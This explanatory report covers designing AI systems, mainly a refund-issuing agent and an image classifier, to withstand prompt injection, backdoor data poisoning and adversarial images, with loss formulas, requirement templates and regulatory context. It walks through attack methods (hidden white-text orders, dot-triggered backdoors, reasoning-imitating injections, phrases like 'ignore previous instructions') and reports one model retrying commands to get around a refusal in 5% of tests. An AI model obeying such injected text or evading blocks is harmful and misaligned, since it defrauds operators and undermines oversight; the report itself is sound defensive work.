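# Designing AI-assisted systems to detect, contain and recover from adversarial attacks

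## The three attacks and what resilience means

An AI-assisted system is software in which a learned model makes some of the judgements or takes some of the actions. Examples include a spam filter and a customer-service assistant that can look up an order and pay out a refund. Attackers can use stolen passwords or unpatched servers against such a system, as they can against any software, but they can also exploit the learned model, because its behaviour depends on data and strangers supply much of that data. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists some of the better-known results, in which altered images have made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs and made autonomous vehicles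 swerve into oncoming lanes.

Three attacks concern designers most directly. Prompt injection is text written by an attacker that a language model follows as if it came from the operator or user. Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from, or with the documents and stored memory it uses. An adversarial input is an image or other input altered to make a model give a wrong output. No known defence stops any of them every time, so designers must also plan how to detect an attack, limit the harm, and return the system to a state its owners can trust.

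### The returns desk

An invented online shop illustrates the attacks. It uses two models to handle returns. The first is an agent, a language model connected to tools. It reads customers' tickets, searches a collection of policy documents for the rule that applies, keeps notes on each customer for next time, and can issue refunds. The second is an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories. It judges from customers' photographs whether goods are damaged. The shop retrains the classifier every month on past claims so that it keeps up with new products.

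An attacker can carry out prompt injection using only the ticket form. A customer writes two ordinary sentences about a late parcel, then adds a paragraph in white type on a white background, stating that a supervisor has approved the claim and that the agent should refund £900 at once. A clerk glancing at the ticket sees only the complaint, but the agent reads all of the text, treats the hidden paragraph as an order from the shop, and pays. The agent is now hijacked, meaning that it follows an attacker's instructions, even though nobody has broken into any system. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instructions were in material that the agent reads as part of its work, which could also have been a web page or an email. The attack can last beyond this ticket through the agent's notes. If the hidden paragraph also tells the agent to record that this customer never has to send photographs,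 the agent will find that false note when it handles the customer's next claim.

Data poisoning takes longer. An attacker breaks a few cheap items, sticks a small blue dot on each, and sends in photographs with honest claims. The shop pays, files the pictures as examples of damage, and retrains the classifier on them at the end of the month. If the dot appears on enough damaged goods and nowhere else, the classifier may learn to treat it as a sign of damage. The attacker then photographs an intact laptop with a blue dot on the lid. Behaviour that is trained into a model and appears only when a chosen trigger is present is called a backdoor. Poisoning the policy store is quicker. Suppose the shop copies some documents from a folder it shares with suppliers. Someone with access to the folder adds a page stating that electronics need no inspection, and the agent retrieves that page whenever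 a customer returns a phone.

An attacker who uses an adversarial input alters a single photograph and leaves the training data and the policy store alone. The crude version is to paint a crack onto a picture of an intact vase, which would probably fool a clerk too. The subtler version changes many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, chosen to raise the classifier's score for "damaged" past the threshold. Vassilev and colleagues explain that images suit this attack because pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which small changes will move the score most.

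### Instructions and data in one stream

The hidden paragraph works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the policy documents and the customer's ticket as one sequence of text. The software splits this sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns every token into a list of numbers by the same procedure, whoever wrote it. The model then computes which token is likely to come next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that there is no distinction between "data" and "instructions" at this level. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats that line as a command, although the developer intended the CV to be data.

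SQL injection is an older flaw that looks much the same. A visitor types a fragment of a database command into a web form, the website's code pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. Vassilev and colleagues call the two flaws similar because in both the attacker sends instructions through a channel meant for data. David C agrees but thinks it is dangerous to rely on the comparison, because SQL injection has a fix. A parameterised query sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, and the engine never runs the text as a command, whatever it contains. This works because the engine treats commands and data differently. A language model treats them the same way, so he thinks nobody may ever fix its flaw completely.

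Developers try to mark the parts with delimiters around the ticket or with role tags, which label a stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts such labels as good engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary. A label is itself just more input. Training can teach a model to give it weight, but other features of the text can still outweigh it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) cites earlier studies in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged. The paper's own experiments show that how much a model confuses roles predicts whether an injection will succeed, including in standard attacks on agents.

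Ordinary computers face a version of the same problem because they keep programs and data in one shared memory. Engineers added outside enforcement in the hardware, the running system and the programming language, but each measure blocked only certain attacks. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) draws this comparison and proves that a language model without its own enforced separation of instructions and data cannot prevent every injection.

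### What the attacker controls, and when

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Stage and capabilities are the most useful for planning a defence, because they show where the attacker's material enters and how long it stays. The main division is between attacks during training and attacks on a deployed model. Here are the attacks on the returns desk, sorted that way.

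| Attack on the returns desk | What the attacker controls | When | Class in Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden paragraph in a ticket | Text the agent reads | Live, as the agent handles the ticket | Indirect prompt injection |
| Blue dots in past claims | Part of the training data, then a live photograph | Planted before retraining, used after it | Backdoor poisoning |
| False page in the policy store | A stored document | Planted at any time, active at each retrieval | Indirect prompt injection |
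| Altered photograph of a vase | One live input | Live, as the classifier judges it | Evasion |

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the live input, which gives the shop two chances to catch it. The blue-dot scheme is also a form of clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker does not control how the training examples are labelled. The broken goods really were broken, so a clerk who rechecked every label in the training set would find no mistake.

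How to classify the false policy page is debatable. Vassilev and colleagues class it as indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls a resource that the model reads at runtime and does not alter the model's training. For recovery, however, the page is more like poisoned training data. It keeps misleading the agent after the attacker has left, it affects customers who have nothing to do with the attack, and somebody has to find and remove it. These are good reasons to treat it as data poisoning when planning a defence.

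The table leaves out some capabilities in the taxonomy. Query access is the ability to submit inputs and see the results. Every customer has a weak form of it, since they can learn from each small claim something about which photographs the shop accepts. Model control matters if the shop starts from a classifier that a stranger trained and published. Researchers have shown that backdoors in such models can survive further training by the new owner.

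Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and its training data, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing and works through the ordinary interface, and many real attackers fall somewhere in between. An attacker who knows the defences can mount an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat those particular defences. The shop should not rely much on secrecy, because black-box attacks are the most practical kind, according to the taxonomy.

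The £900 refund violates integrity because the system does the attacker's work instead of its own. The attacker could also use the same hidden paragraph to breach privacy, by making the agent copy another customer's address into its reply, or to attack availability, by giving the agent a long, pointless task before each answer so that honest customers have to wait.

### Resilience and robustness

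A system is robust against an attack if the attack fails, for example because the agent ignores the hidden paragraph or the classifier identifies the vase as intact. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, defines robustness more broadly as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The same chapter defines resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, and to degrade "safely and gracefully" when some loss of function is unavoidable.

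Suppose the shop installs a filter that stops 99 out of 100 injections, and that each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 500 tickets gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99.3%. On average five succeed, and at £900 each they cost the shop £4,500. If the shop also requires a clerk's approval for refunds over £50, the average loss falls to £250 with the same filter. The filter makes the system more robust, and the refund limit makes it more resilient. Real attackers are worse than this calculation suggests, because they learn from their failures and their attempts are not independent.

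More robustness is always welcome, but Vassilev and colleagues report that models optimised to withstand attack may lose accuracy on ordinary inputs, and that most defences have been shown to work in trials but not proven. For language models, they describe the alternative of designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can access it.

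Security engineers made a similar assumption about computer networks well before agents existed. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri et al., 2021), NIST's engineering guide to the subject, assumes that a capable adversary will sometimes get in and may stay. It defines cyber resiliency as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" attacks and other adverse conditions. At the returns desk, the shop anticipates attacks by deciding in advance who may suspend refunds and by keeping a clean copy of the policy store. It withstands an attack if honest customers still get their money, perhaps more slowly, with clerks approving payments by hand. It recovers by restoring the damaged parts, and Ross and colleagues think the main difficulty is knowing how far to trust what has been restored. Last month's classifier, for example, may already have learned the blue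 dot. The shop adapts by changing the system in response to new threats, for instance by no longer copying policies from the shared folder.

Their guide focuses on patient, well-funded intruders who spend months inside a government network. The returns desk faces attackers with fewer resources, but it is more exposed because they can reach the agent through a public form without finding a flaw in the shop's defences.

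A narrower term, adversarial resilience, has come into use for agents. It means the capacity of an agentic system to withstand, detect and recover from attempts to exploit its capabilities. Unlike the four-part definition, it includes detection but leaves out anticipating and adapting. Including detection makes sense because agents can make hundreds of payments before anyone looks. But Ross and colleagues state that a system can withstand an attack nobody has noticed, and the £50 ceiling is one example. Some recovery doesn't depend on detection either. If the shop rebuilds its policy store every night from originals that the attacker cannot reach, a false page lasts a day at most, even if nobody notices it.

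*R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on the safety of advanced AI, makes a different distinction. It uses "resistance" for robustness against known threats and "resilience" for recovery and adaptation under unforeseen ones, with a procedure for halting an unsafe system and rebuilding it from a verified checkpoint. The checkpoint also suits the returns desk, but limiting resilience to unforeseen threats does not, because prompt injection is thoroughly known and still gets through. The shop needs to be able to recover from it just as much as from an unforeseen attack.

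### Detection, containment and recovery

For design purposes, resilience consists of three jobs. Detection is noticing that an attack is under way or has happened. Containment is limiting the harm, either through restrictions built in beforehand, such as the refund ceiling, or through action after an alarm, such as suspending the agent's access to payments. Recovery is returning the system and its data to a trusted state and repairing effects outside the system, such as payments already made.

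Recovery depends on what the attacker controlled. The altered photograph leaves the classifier unchanged, so the shop only has to recover the money and recheck similar claims. After the hidden paragraph, the shop must also search the agent's notes for anything the attacker had it write there. Poisoned claims take the most work, because the shop has to identify the bad pictures, retrain the classifier without them, and review the decisions the classifier made in the meantime. It can't do any of this without a record of which claims were used in each month's training.

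A system can pass every functional test and have none of these measures. NIST advises developers to measure accuracy on test sets that are "representative of conditions of expected use". This is the right way to check that a system does its job, but an attacker picks inputs that nobody expected. The poisoned classifier performs as well as a clean one on photographs without a blue dot, so its test score doesn't reveal the poisoning. If the shop draws its test pictures from the same past claims as its training pictures, some of them will have dots too, and recognising those dots will raise the classifier's score.

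The agent's tests wouldn't reveal missing protections either. Suppose the shop replays 1,000 old tickets, all small claims from honest customers, and the agent settles 980 correctly. An engineer could remove the refund ceiling, the payment log and the clean copy of the policy store, rerun the test and still get 980. No test will fail because these measures are missing unless the shop writes them into the system's requirements.

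## Writing resilience into a system's requirements

The shop could not test a requirement such as "The agent shall be secure against prompt injection", because a tester who tries 200 injections without success learns only about those 200. The requirement is also probably false from the start, since no known defence stops every injection. A testable requirement allows for an injection succeeding and specifies how much money may leave the shop, how soon somebody has to notice, and what the shop will restore afterwards.

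The designer starts with something an attacker controls, such as the text of a ticket, and works out the worst result the attacker could get from it. The requirement then forbids or limits that result in terms a person can check without looking inside the model. For example, "False refunds never exceed £3,500 in one incident" meets this standard because a clerk can add up the payments, but "The agent ignores false orders" does not.

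The shop can start from a published list of threats and keep those that could reach its own system. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists 93 threats: 26 from MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems), 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from the research literature.

### The requirement entry

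Each remaining threat gets one entry. The middle column below is the blank form, and the right-hand column shows it filled in for the hidden paragraph.

| Field | What to write | Hidden paragraph in a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can alter | Inputs, stored data or components that an outsider can change | The text of any ticket and, through it, the agent's notes |
| What must not happen | A result that someone can observe from outside the model | False refunds above the loss limit; false notes that survive recovery |
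| Detection signal and deadline | What raises the alarm, who receives it, and how soon after the attack begins | Ten or more refunds in two hours with no photograph on file; the duty clerk knows within 3 hours |
| Largest tolerable loss | A sum or a count for one incident | £3,500 |
| Recovery deadline | Time from the alarm to normal service | Clerks paying refunds by hand within 1 hour; agent back within 2 working days |
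| Trusted state to return to | An exact version, and the reason for trusting it | The last nightly copy of the notes from before the first false refund |
| Person responsible | Someone who may stop the system without asking, and a deputy | Head of customer service; the duty clerk at night |
| Test | A procedure with a pass mark | In a copy of the system, a script replaces the agent and requests £50 refunds as fast as it can. Pass: payments stop at or below £3,500 and staff meet both recovery deadlines |

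The test uses a script that behaves like a fully hijacked agent, because a real injection might fail and the shop would then learn nothing about its limits. The script tests everything around the model, whichever model the shop uses. The shop still needs separate tests of how often injections succeed.

It is easy to write a requirement without making clear who is responsible for stopping the agent. If the alarm sounds at two in the morning and the duty clerk is afraid to switch off refunds without a manager's permission, the time needed to stop the agent depends on how soon the clerk can reach the manager.

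The same form works for the blue-dot attack, but the answers are very different. The attacker alters some of the training photographs, the detection deadline may be weeks, and the trusted state is the last classifier the shop trained before the first dotted claim arrived. To specify that trusted state, the shop would have to keep its old classifiers, which many teams would otherwise overwrite.

### A bound on the loss

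The £3,500 comes from a short calculation. Let *r* be the most refunds the agent can issue in an hour, *c* the most it can pay in one refund, *d* the hours until somebody detects the attack, and *s* the further hours until the agent stops paying. Even if every refund in that time is false and for the full amount, the loss *L* satisfies

*L* ≤ *r* × *c* × (*d* + *s*).

If an attack triggers 20 refunds an hour at £50 each, and takes 3 hours to detect and another half an hour to stop, the loss is 20 × £50 × 3.5 = £3,500. Here is the effect of changing each number.

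| Change | Refunds per hour | Cap | Hours to detect | Hours to stop | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | £50 | 3 | 0.5 | £3,500 |
| Lower rate | 10 | £50 | 3 | 0.5 | £1,750 |
| Lower cap | 20 | £20 | 3 | 0.5 | £1,400 |
| Faster detection | 20 | £50 | 1 | 0.5 | £1,500 |
| Instant stop after the alarm | 20 | £50 | 3 | 0 | £3,000 |
| Lower rate and cap, faster detection | 10 | £20 | 1 | 0.5 | £300 |

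Each hour of delay costs up to £1,000 at the original settings, so a better alarm is worth far more to this shop than a quicker off switch. The owner can also use the formula to work out the longest delay she can allow for a given loss. If she can tolerate only £2,000 and keeps the rate and the cap unchanged, *d* + *s* must be at most 2 hours, which leaves an hour and a half for detection.

The bound holds only if the payment software enforces *r* and *c* as hard limits. If 20 refunds an hour is just the usual traffic and the software would accept 600, the attacker can use all 600 and the bound is £105,000. Instructing the agent to keep refunds under £50 doesn't set a hard limit either, since a hijacked agent can ignore the instruction. The rate also has to cover the whole system. If the shop runs five copies of the agent and allows each one 20 refunds an hour, *r* is 100. Splitting payments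 doesn't let the attacker exceed the bound. The £900 demand in the hidden paragraph becomes 18 refunds of £50, which take 54 minutes at the permitted rate and are already included in the bound.

Detection time is the weakest term, because the shop can set a cap but can't guarantee that it will notice an attack. An attacker who takes four refunds an hour never triggers an alarm set at ten refunds in two hours. At £200 an hour, the total passes £3,500 after seventeen and a half hours. The entry therefore needs another signal for slow attacks. If a clerk compared refunds with photographs every 12 hours and stopped the agent within half an hour of finding a mismatch, this attacker would get at most £2,500.

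The bound also covers only one incident. If the shop restarts the agent with the attacker's false notes still in place, the time period starts over.

Some harms can't be priced for the formula. Suppose the hijacked agent copies customers' addresses into its replies. If the software lets the agent open one record per ticket and 20 tickets an hour, 70 customers are exposed in three and a half hours. The shop can count those customers, but it can't put an upper limit on the harm to someone hiding from a violent former partner, and stopping the agent doesn't make the address secret again. Physical injury is similar. If the shop resells returned goods that the classifier has passed as undamaged, a cracked heater could burn somebody. For harms like these, the "largest tolerable loss" field should read "none", and the control has to work before the action happens. The shop might withhold the address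 book from the agent, or have a person inspect every heater.

### The agencies' guidance of May 2026

Government agencies have given similar advice. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with CISA, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it is the first cyber security guidance from these five countries specifically on agents.

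The agencies give their main advice at the end of the guidance. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan deployments by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The body breaks this advice down into design choices.

A fail-safe default determines what a system does when it is unsure or partly broken. The agencies recommend that agents stop and hand over to a human reviewer. At the returns desk, if the classifier is offline, the agent pays nothing and a clerk takes the claim. Paying small claims anyway would be quicker and would please customers, but it would let an attacker get paid by taking the classifier offline. The agencies also want systems to degrade gracefully. For example, the agent could keep answering questions about deliveries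 while refunds are turned off.

The agencies recommend keeping versions of the system so that operators can roll it back to "known-good agent behaviours". Rollback restores the agent but doesn't undo its past actions, including any payments it has made. The agencies therefore also ask for ways to reverse the agent's actions, and for a risk assessment that sorts actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

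Phased deployment means giving an agent little access at first, widening it when evaluations justify doing so, and narrowing it again after failures. The shop could have the agent draft decisions for a month while clerks make the payments, then let it pay up to £10, and then up to £50.

The agencies' example for containment resembles the returns desk. An organisation's agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker then compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up, the attacker can use account functions that should need a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The remedies are to grant only the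 permissions needed, check every request, and put barriers between agents.

In another of the agencies' scenarios, which bears on the detection field, a hijacked purchasing agent approves payments under its own trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and nobody notices for some time. An alarm for unauthorised logins would miss this. Counting refunds with no photograph on file works better because it measures what the agent did, regardless of the identity it used. The agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that organisations write and test procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise".

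Finally, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For repetitive work, they suggest also considering other solutions, such as abolishing a process that has little value.

### What the advice costs

An obvious objection is that these limits give up much of the benefit of agents, which people buy because they can act alone on loosely specified goals. If an organisation confines agents to repetitive, well-defined, low-risk work and has people approve the rest, ordinary software could do much of what the agents still do. Organisations also already use agents for riskier work. The guidance itself opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities".

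The £50 ceiling costs the returns desk a modest amount. Suppose 150 claims arrive each day, 30 of them for more than £50, and a clerk needs five minutes for each. Clerks spend two and a half hours a day on the large claims, and the agent saves them ten hours on the rest. Letting the agent settle claims of up to £900 would save those two and a half hours as well, worth about £13,700 a year at £15 an hour, but it would also raise the largest loss from £3,500 to £63,000. If every successful attack caused the largest loss, the £50 ceiling would save more than it costs as long as attacks succeeded at least once every four years or so. A public form that pays out money will probably attract attackers more often than that.

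Risk depends on an agent's permissions as well as its task. An agent that can pay £50 at a time, 20 times an hour, is doing fairly low-risk work with money, but the work would no longer be low-risk if the agent could issue unlimited refunds and see every customer's address. The agencies write that an agent's privileges directly determine the risk it can introduce. A designer can often bring a task within the agencies' restriction by limiting what the agent may do.

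The objection is stronger when the action can't be taken on a small scale. An agent that isolates infected machines at a power company is useful because it acts in seconds, and waiting for approval could do more damage than an occasional mistake. The agencies' advice isn't entirely consistent here. They restrict agents to low-risk tasks, but they also recommend that high-stakes actions require human approval in addition to agreement among several agents, which would be unnecessary if everyone followed the restriction. The agencies intend the restriction to loosen as the field matures, but they give no test for maturity and concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". An organisation that wants to extend its agent's powers will therefore have trouble showing that the extension is justified.

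Their order of priorities still seems right for any agent that reads text from strangers and can take irreversible actions. The blanket limit to low-risk tasks is harder to defend. Setting a maximum loss in each task's entry would serve the same purpose and exclude fewer tasks.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The guidance is only advice, but the European Union has put some of the same ideas into law for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lives. They must also be resilient to outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

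Paragraph 5 requires technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. These verbs cover detection, containment and recovery, so a provider that relied on prevention alone would have difficulty showing that it complied. The list does not mention prompt injection, which probably falls under the general duty to resist outsiders. It may also count as an adversarial example, which the article describes as an input designed to make the model err.

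Paragraph 4, which deals with errors and faults, allows providers to use backup and fail-safe plans but does not require them. A provider could read these plans as a precaution against accidents, but switching to manual refunds works equally well whether the classifier has crashed or an attacker has fooled it. For systems that keep learning after release, the paragraph also requires measures against biased outputs feeding back into later inputs. A classifier that retrains on claims it approved has that kind of feedback loop.

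How much a system must do to meet Article 15 depends on the circumstances and the risks, and the article sets no deadline or loss limit. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the standards and benchmarks that will make them measurable. One such standard, prEN 18282, is in draft. In its listing for the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body DIN repeats Article 15's list of attacks and promises objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 July 2026.

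Article 15 binds nobody yet, partly because the standards are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law to 2 August 2028. It left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but narrowed its reach, partly by removing AI in machinery from its direct scope. The Commission can also limit the article's requirements for AI in certain other products if the product's own safety law gives at least equal protection. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and satisfies the conditions there. Systems already on the market when the AI Act's high-risk rules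 begin to apply are still exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The returns desk almost certainly falls outside the article. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises stand-alone high-risk systems as those in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the amendments added no new uses. Refunds for vases aren't an essential service. The article would probably apply if the shop sold its agent to a city council to decide benefit claims.

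### The ETSI baseline

The shop can follow a technical standard without waiting for a law to cover it. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223), published in 2025 by the European standards organisation ETSI, applies to any AI system intended for deployment. Its introduction names both indirect prompt injection and data poisoning. The standard has 13 principles, with 72 trackable items under them, in five phases from design to disposal.

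Principle 2, to design "for security as well as functionality and performance", requires developers and operators to make sure that a system can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and its own failure. They may give it only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and they must keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts to support incident response. Other provisions require the organisation to have, and test, an incident management plan and a recovery plan. A major update to the system should trigger new security testing, as if it were a new model.

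In ETSI standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Operators *shall* log system and user actions and adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, but they only *should* analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches and ensure that they can restore a known good state. A shop could therefore meet every requirement in these provisions without reading its log or keeping a clean copy of the notes. The requirement entry closes both gaps because it must include a signal with a deadline and an exact version to restore.

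ETSI also leaves the operator to set the numbers and to choose controls based on their cost and the organisation's tolerance for risk. The "largest tolerable loss" field records that tolerance so an auditor can compare it with the refund cap.

In December 2025 ETSI reissued the 13 principles as a European Standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on checking whether a system conforms.

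## Detecting prompt injection

The shop's requirement entry sets an alarm for ten refunds in two hours with no photograph on file, but it goes off only after the shop has lost money. The people using an agent are unlikely to warn the shop sooner. Edelman, Rando and colleagues (2026) point out that users tend to see only an agent's final response, so an injection can cause a harmful action without the response showing it. At the returns desk, the user may also be the attacker.

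Software can look for an injection in four places: the text before the model reads it, the model's internal activations as it reads, the action it proposes, and the log of what it has done. The evidence generally improves at each stage, but less time remains to act on it.

### The incoming text

An input filter checks a ticket, web page or retrieved document for prompt injection before the agent reads it. The simplest filters search for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Others are classifiers, small language models that developers train on harmless text and known attacks. They output the probability that a new passage is an attack.

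Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, describe a filter that compares passages by meaning. It turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then measures the distance *d* from the passage to the nearest harmless example and to the nearest known attack, and computes

score = α × *d*(harmless) − β × *d*(attack),

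where α and β are weights that the designer chooses. A high score means that the passage is unlike normal documents and close to an attack. Together with a search for suspicious keywords, this cut the success rate of 847 test attacks on seven language models from 73.2% to 41.0%. It reduced the success of the crudest attacks by 78%, but of the most sophisticated by only 42%. It also flagged 8.2% of harmless passages, mostly text that contains instructions for good reason, such as technical documentation. Adding clearer boundaries in the prompt and a check on the model's output brought attack success down to 8.7% and false alarms to 5.7%. These were fixed attacks on models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, so the rates reveal little about current agents.

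A filter can't judge text whose harm depends on facts recorded elsewhere. For example, "A supervisor approved this refund on Tuesday" could be routine or an attack, depending on whether it is true. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) includes an injection that got past a detector from the company Protect AI. It was a note saying that company policy required staff to log each rescheduled calendar entry by deleting a particular file. The note doesn't sound hostile or tell the agent to ignore its instructions.

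The white paragraph in the ticket is easier to catch. The shop can compare the text a clerk would see on screen with the text the agent would receive, and hold any ticket where the two differ. The same comparison would help with web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report that about 70% of the injections they found were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and headers. But an attacker can get around this check by using ordinary black type, and loses little by doing so if no clerk reads the ticket.

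### The model's internal activity

As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation classifier uses these numbers to score a condition, such as "the model is following an order from a document". A developer trains the classifier to tell apart the activations the model produces on many texts with and without injections. Running the classifier takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. The score depends on how the text affects the model as well as on its wording.

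*Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI added such classifiers to the safeguards around its GPT-5.6 models, though to detect people misusing the models for cyberattacks rather than to detect prompt injection. The shop probably couldn't do the same, because if it rents its model from a laboratory, it receives only text and not the activations. An activation classifier also learns from known attacks, so it may miss new ones. Nasr and colleagues did not include one among the defences they attacked.

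Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it, but an attacker can tamper with that reasoning too. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. In one attack, it wrote a search result that imitated the target's own reasoning and included a made-up policy. The target later referred to this passage as if it were its own earlier thinking, and ran a command that sent out the simulated user's data. Someone skimming the target's reasoning would see a policy, an argument from it and a conclusion, and might not notice that the policy came from the attacker.

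### The proposed action

An agent acts by writing a tool call, such as "refund £50 on order 4417", which other software carries out. Before the call runs, a checker can compare it with the user's original request and decide whether to allow it, block it or ask a person. If a customer asked where her parcel was and the agent proposes a refund, something has gone wrong, whatever the support ticket said. The checker can catch this without reading the full ticket, so an attacker has less opportunity to mislead the checker too.

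Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a check of this sort called Auto-review. A second model reviews certain commands that would run outside a sandbox (a closed-off area where mistakes do little damage). It blocks those it finds unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a refusal in test runs, but the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did in 5% of them, mostly by retrying much the same command. A block should therefore apply to such retries as well as the original command.

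A research defence called MELON tests whether an agent's tool calls came from the user's request or from retrieved material. It runs the agent once as normal and records the calls. It then runs the agent again on the same material, but replaces the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent repeats a call, an instruction in the material probably caused it, because the second run didn't include the user's original request.

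Checks on actions miss attacks in which the harmful action resembles the requested one. These attacks are especially hard to catch at the returns desk, where the attacker is the customer and a false refund is what the customer requested. The shop has to compare the refund call with its own rules by checking whether the order exists, whether a photograph is on file, and whether the refund exceeds the price. It can do this with ordinary database lookups, whose results don't depend on the ticket's wording. These checks still miss an injection that leads to no tool call, such as one that makes the agent give a customer false advice.

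### The logs

A log monitor reads the times, contents and results of past tool calls and raises alerts. Failed calls are one useful signal, because an attacker who doesn't know which tools the agent has, or what it is allowed to open, will often make it request things it can't get. Twenty refused requests in an hour would be unusual for an agent that normally handles late parcels.

Unusual destinations are another signal, because stolen money or data has to go somewhere the attacker can reach. In one attack that Nasr and colleagues report, the agent followed injected instructions to invite an outside Gmail address into a company's Slack workspace. A monitor with a list of the company's own addresses could have flagged the Gmail address. The shop could also check whether several customers' refunds are going to the same bank account.

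Logs don't reveal an attack that looks like normal business. A £50 refund to a customer's usual card, at a normal hour, leaves the same record whether or not the claim was honest. Logs also can't stop the first bad payment. They can only help shorten the detection time *d* in the shop's loss formula.

### How common injections are

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "forget past commands". They reviewed the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles that only quoted them, and found that more than half of the matches were false. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

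Site operators had placed about 81% of the confirmed injections on their own pages, often to confuse, detect or turn away AI systems that collect web content, so many of them weren't the kind of attack that matters to the shop. The most common wording was a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Only 220 came from users, in comments and similar posts, which are the closest equivalent to a customer's ticket.

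Few of these texts worked when the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing them. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, but was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Stripping a page down to its words apparently removes clues about which text is part of the article.

Criminals have started to use the method too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, the attacker used a fake documentation page for a programming library to tell coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, with the money going to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested the page on an agent running 26 different models, and four of them paid. The other campaign imitated the cryptocurrency service DeBank. Two models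 rated the fake site as legitimate, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison.

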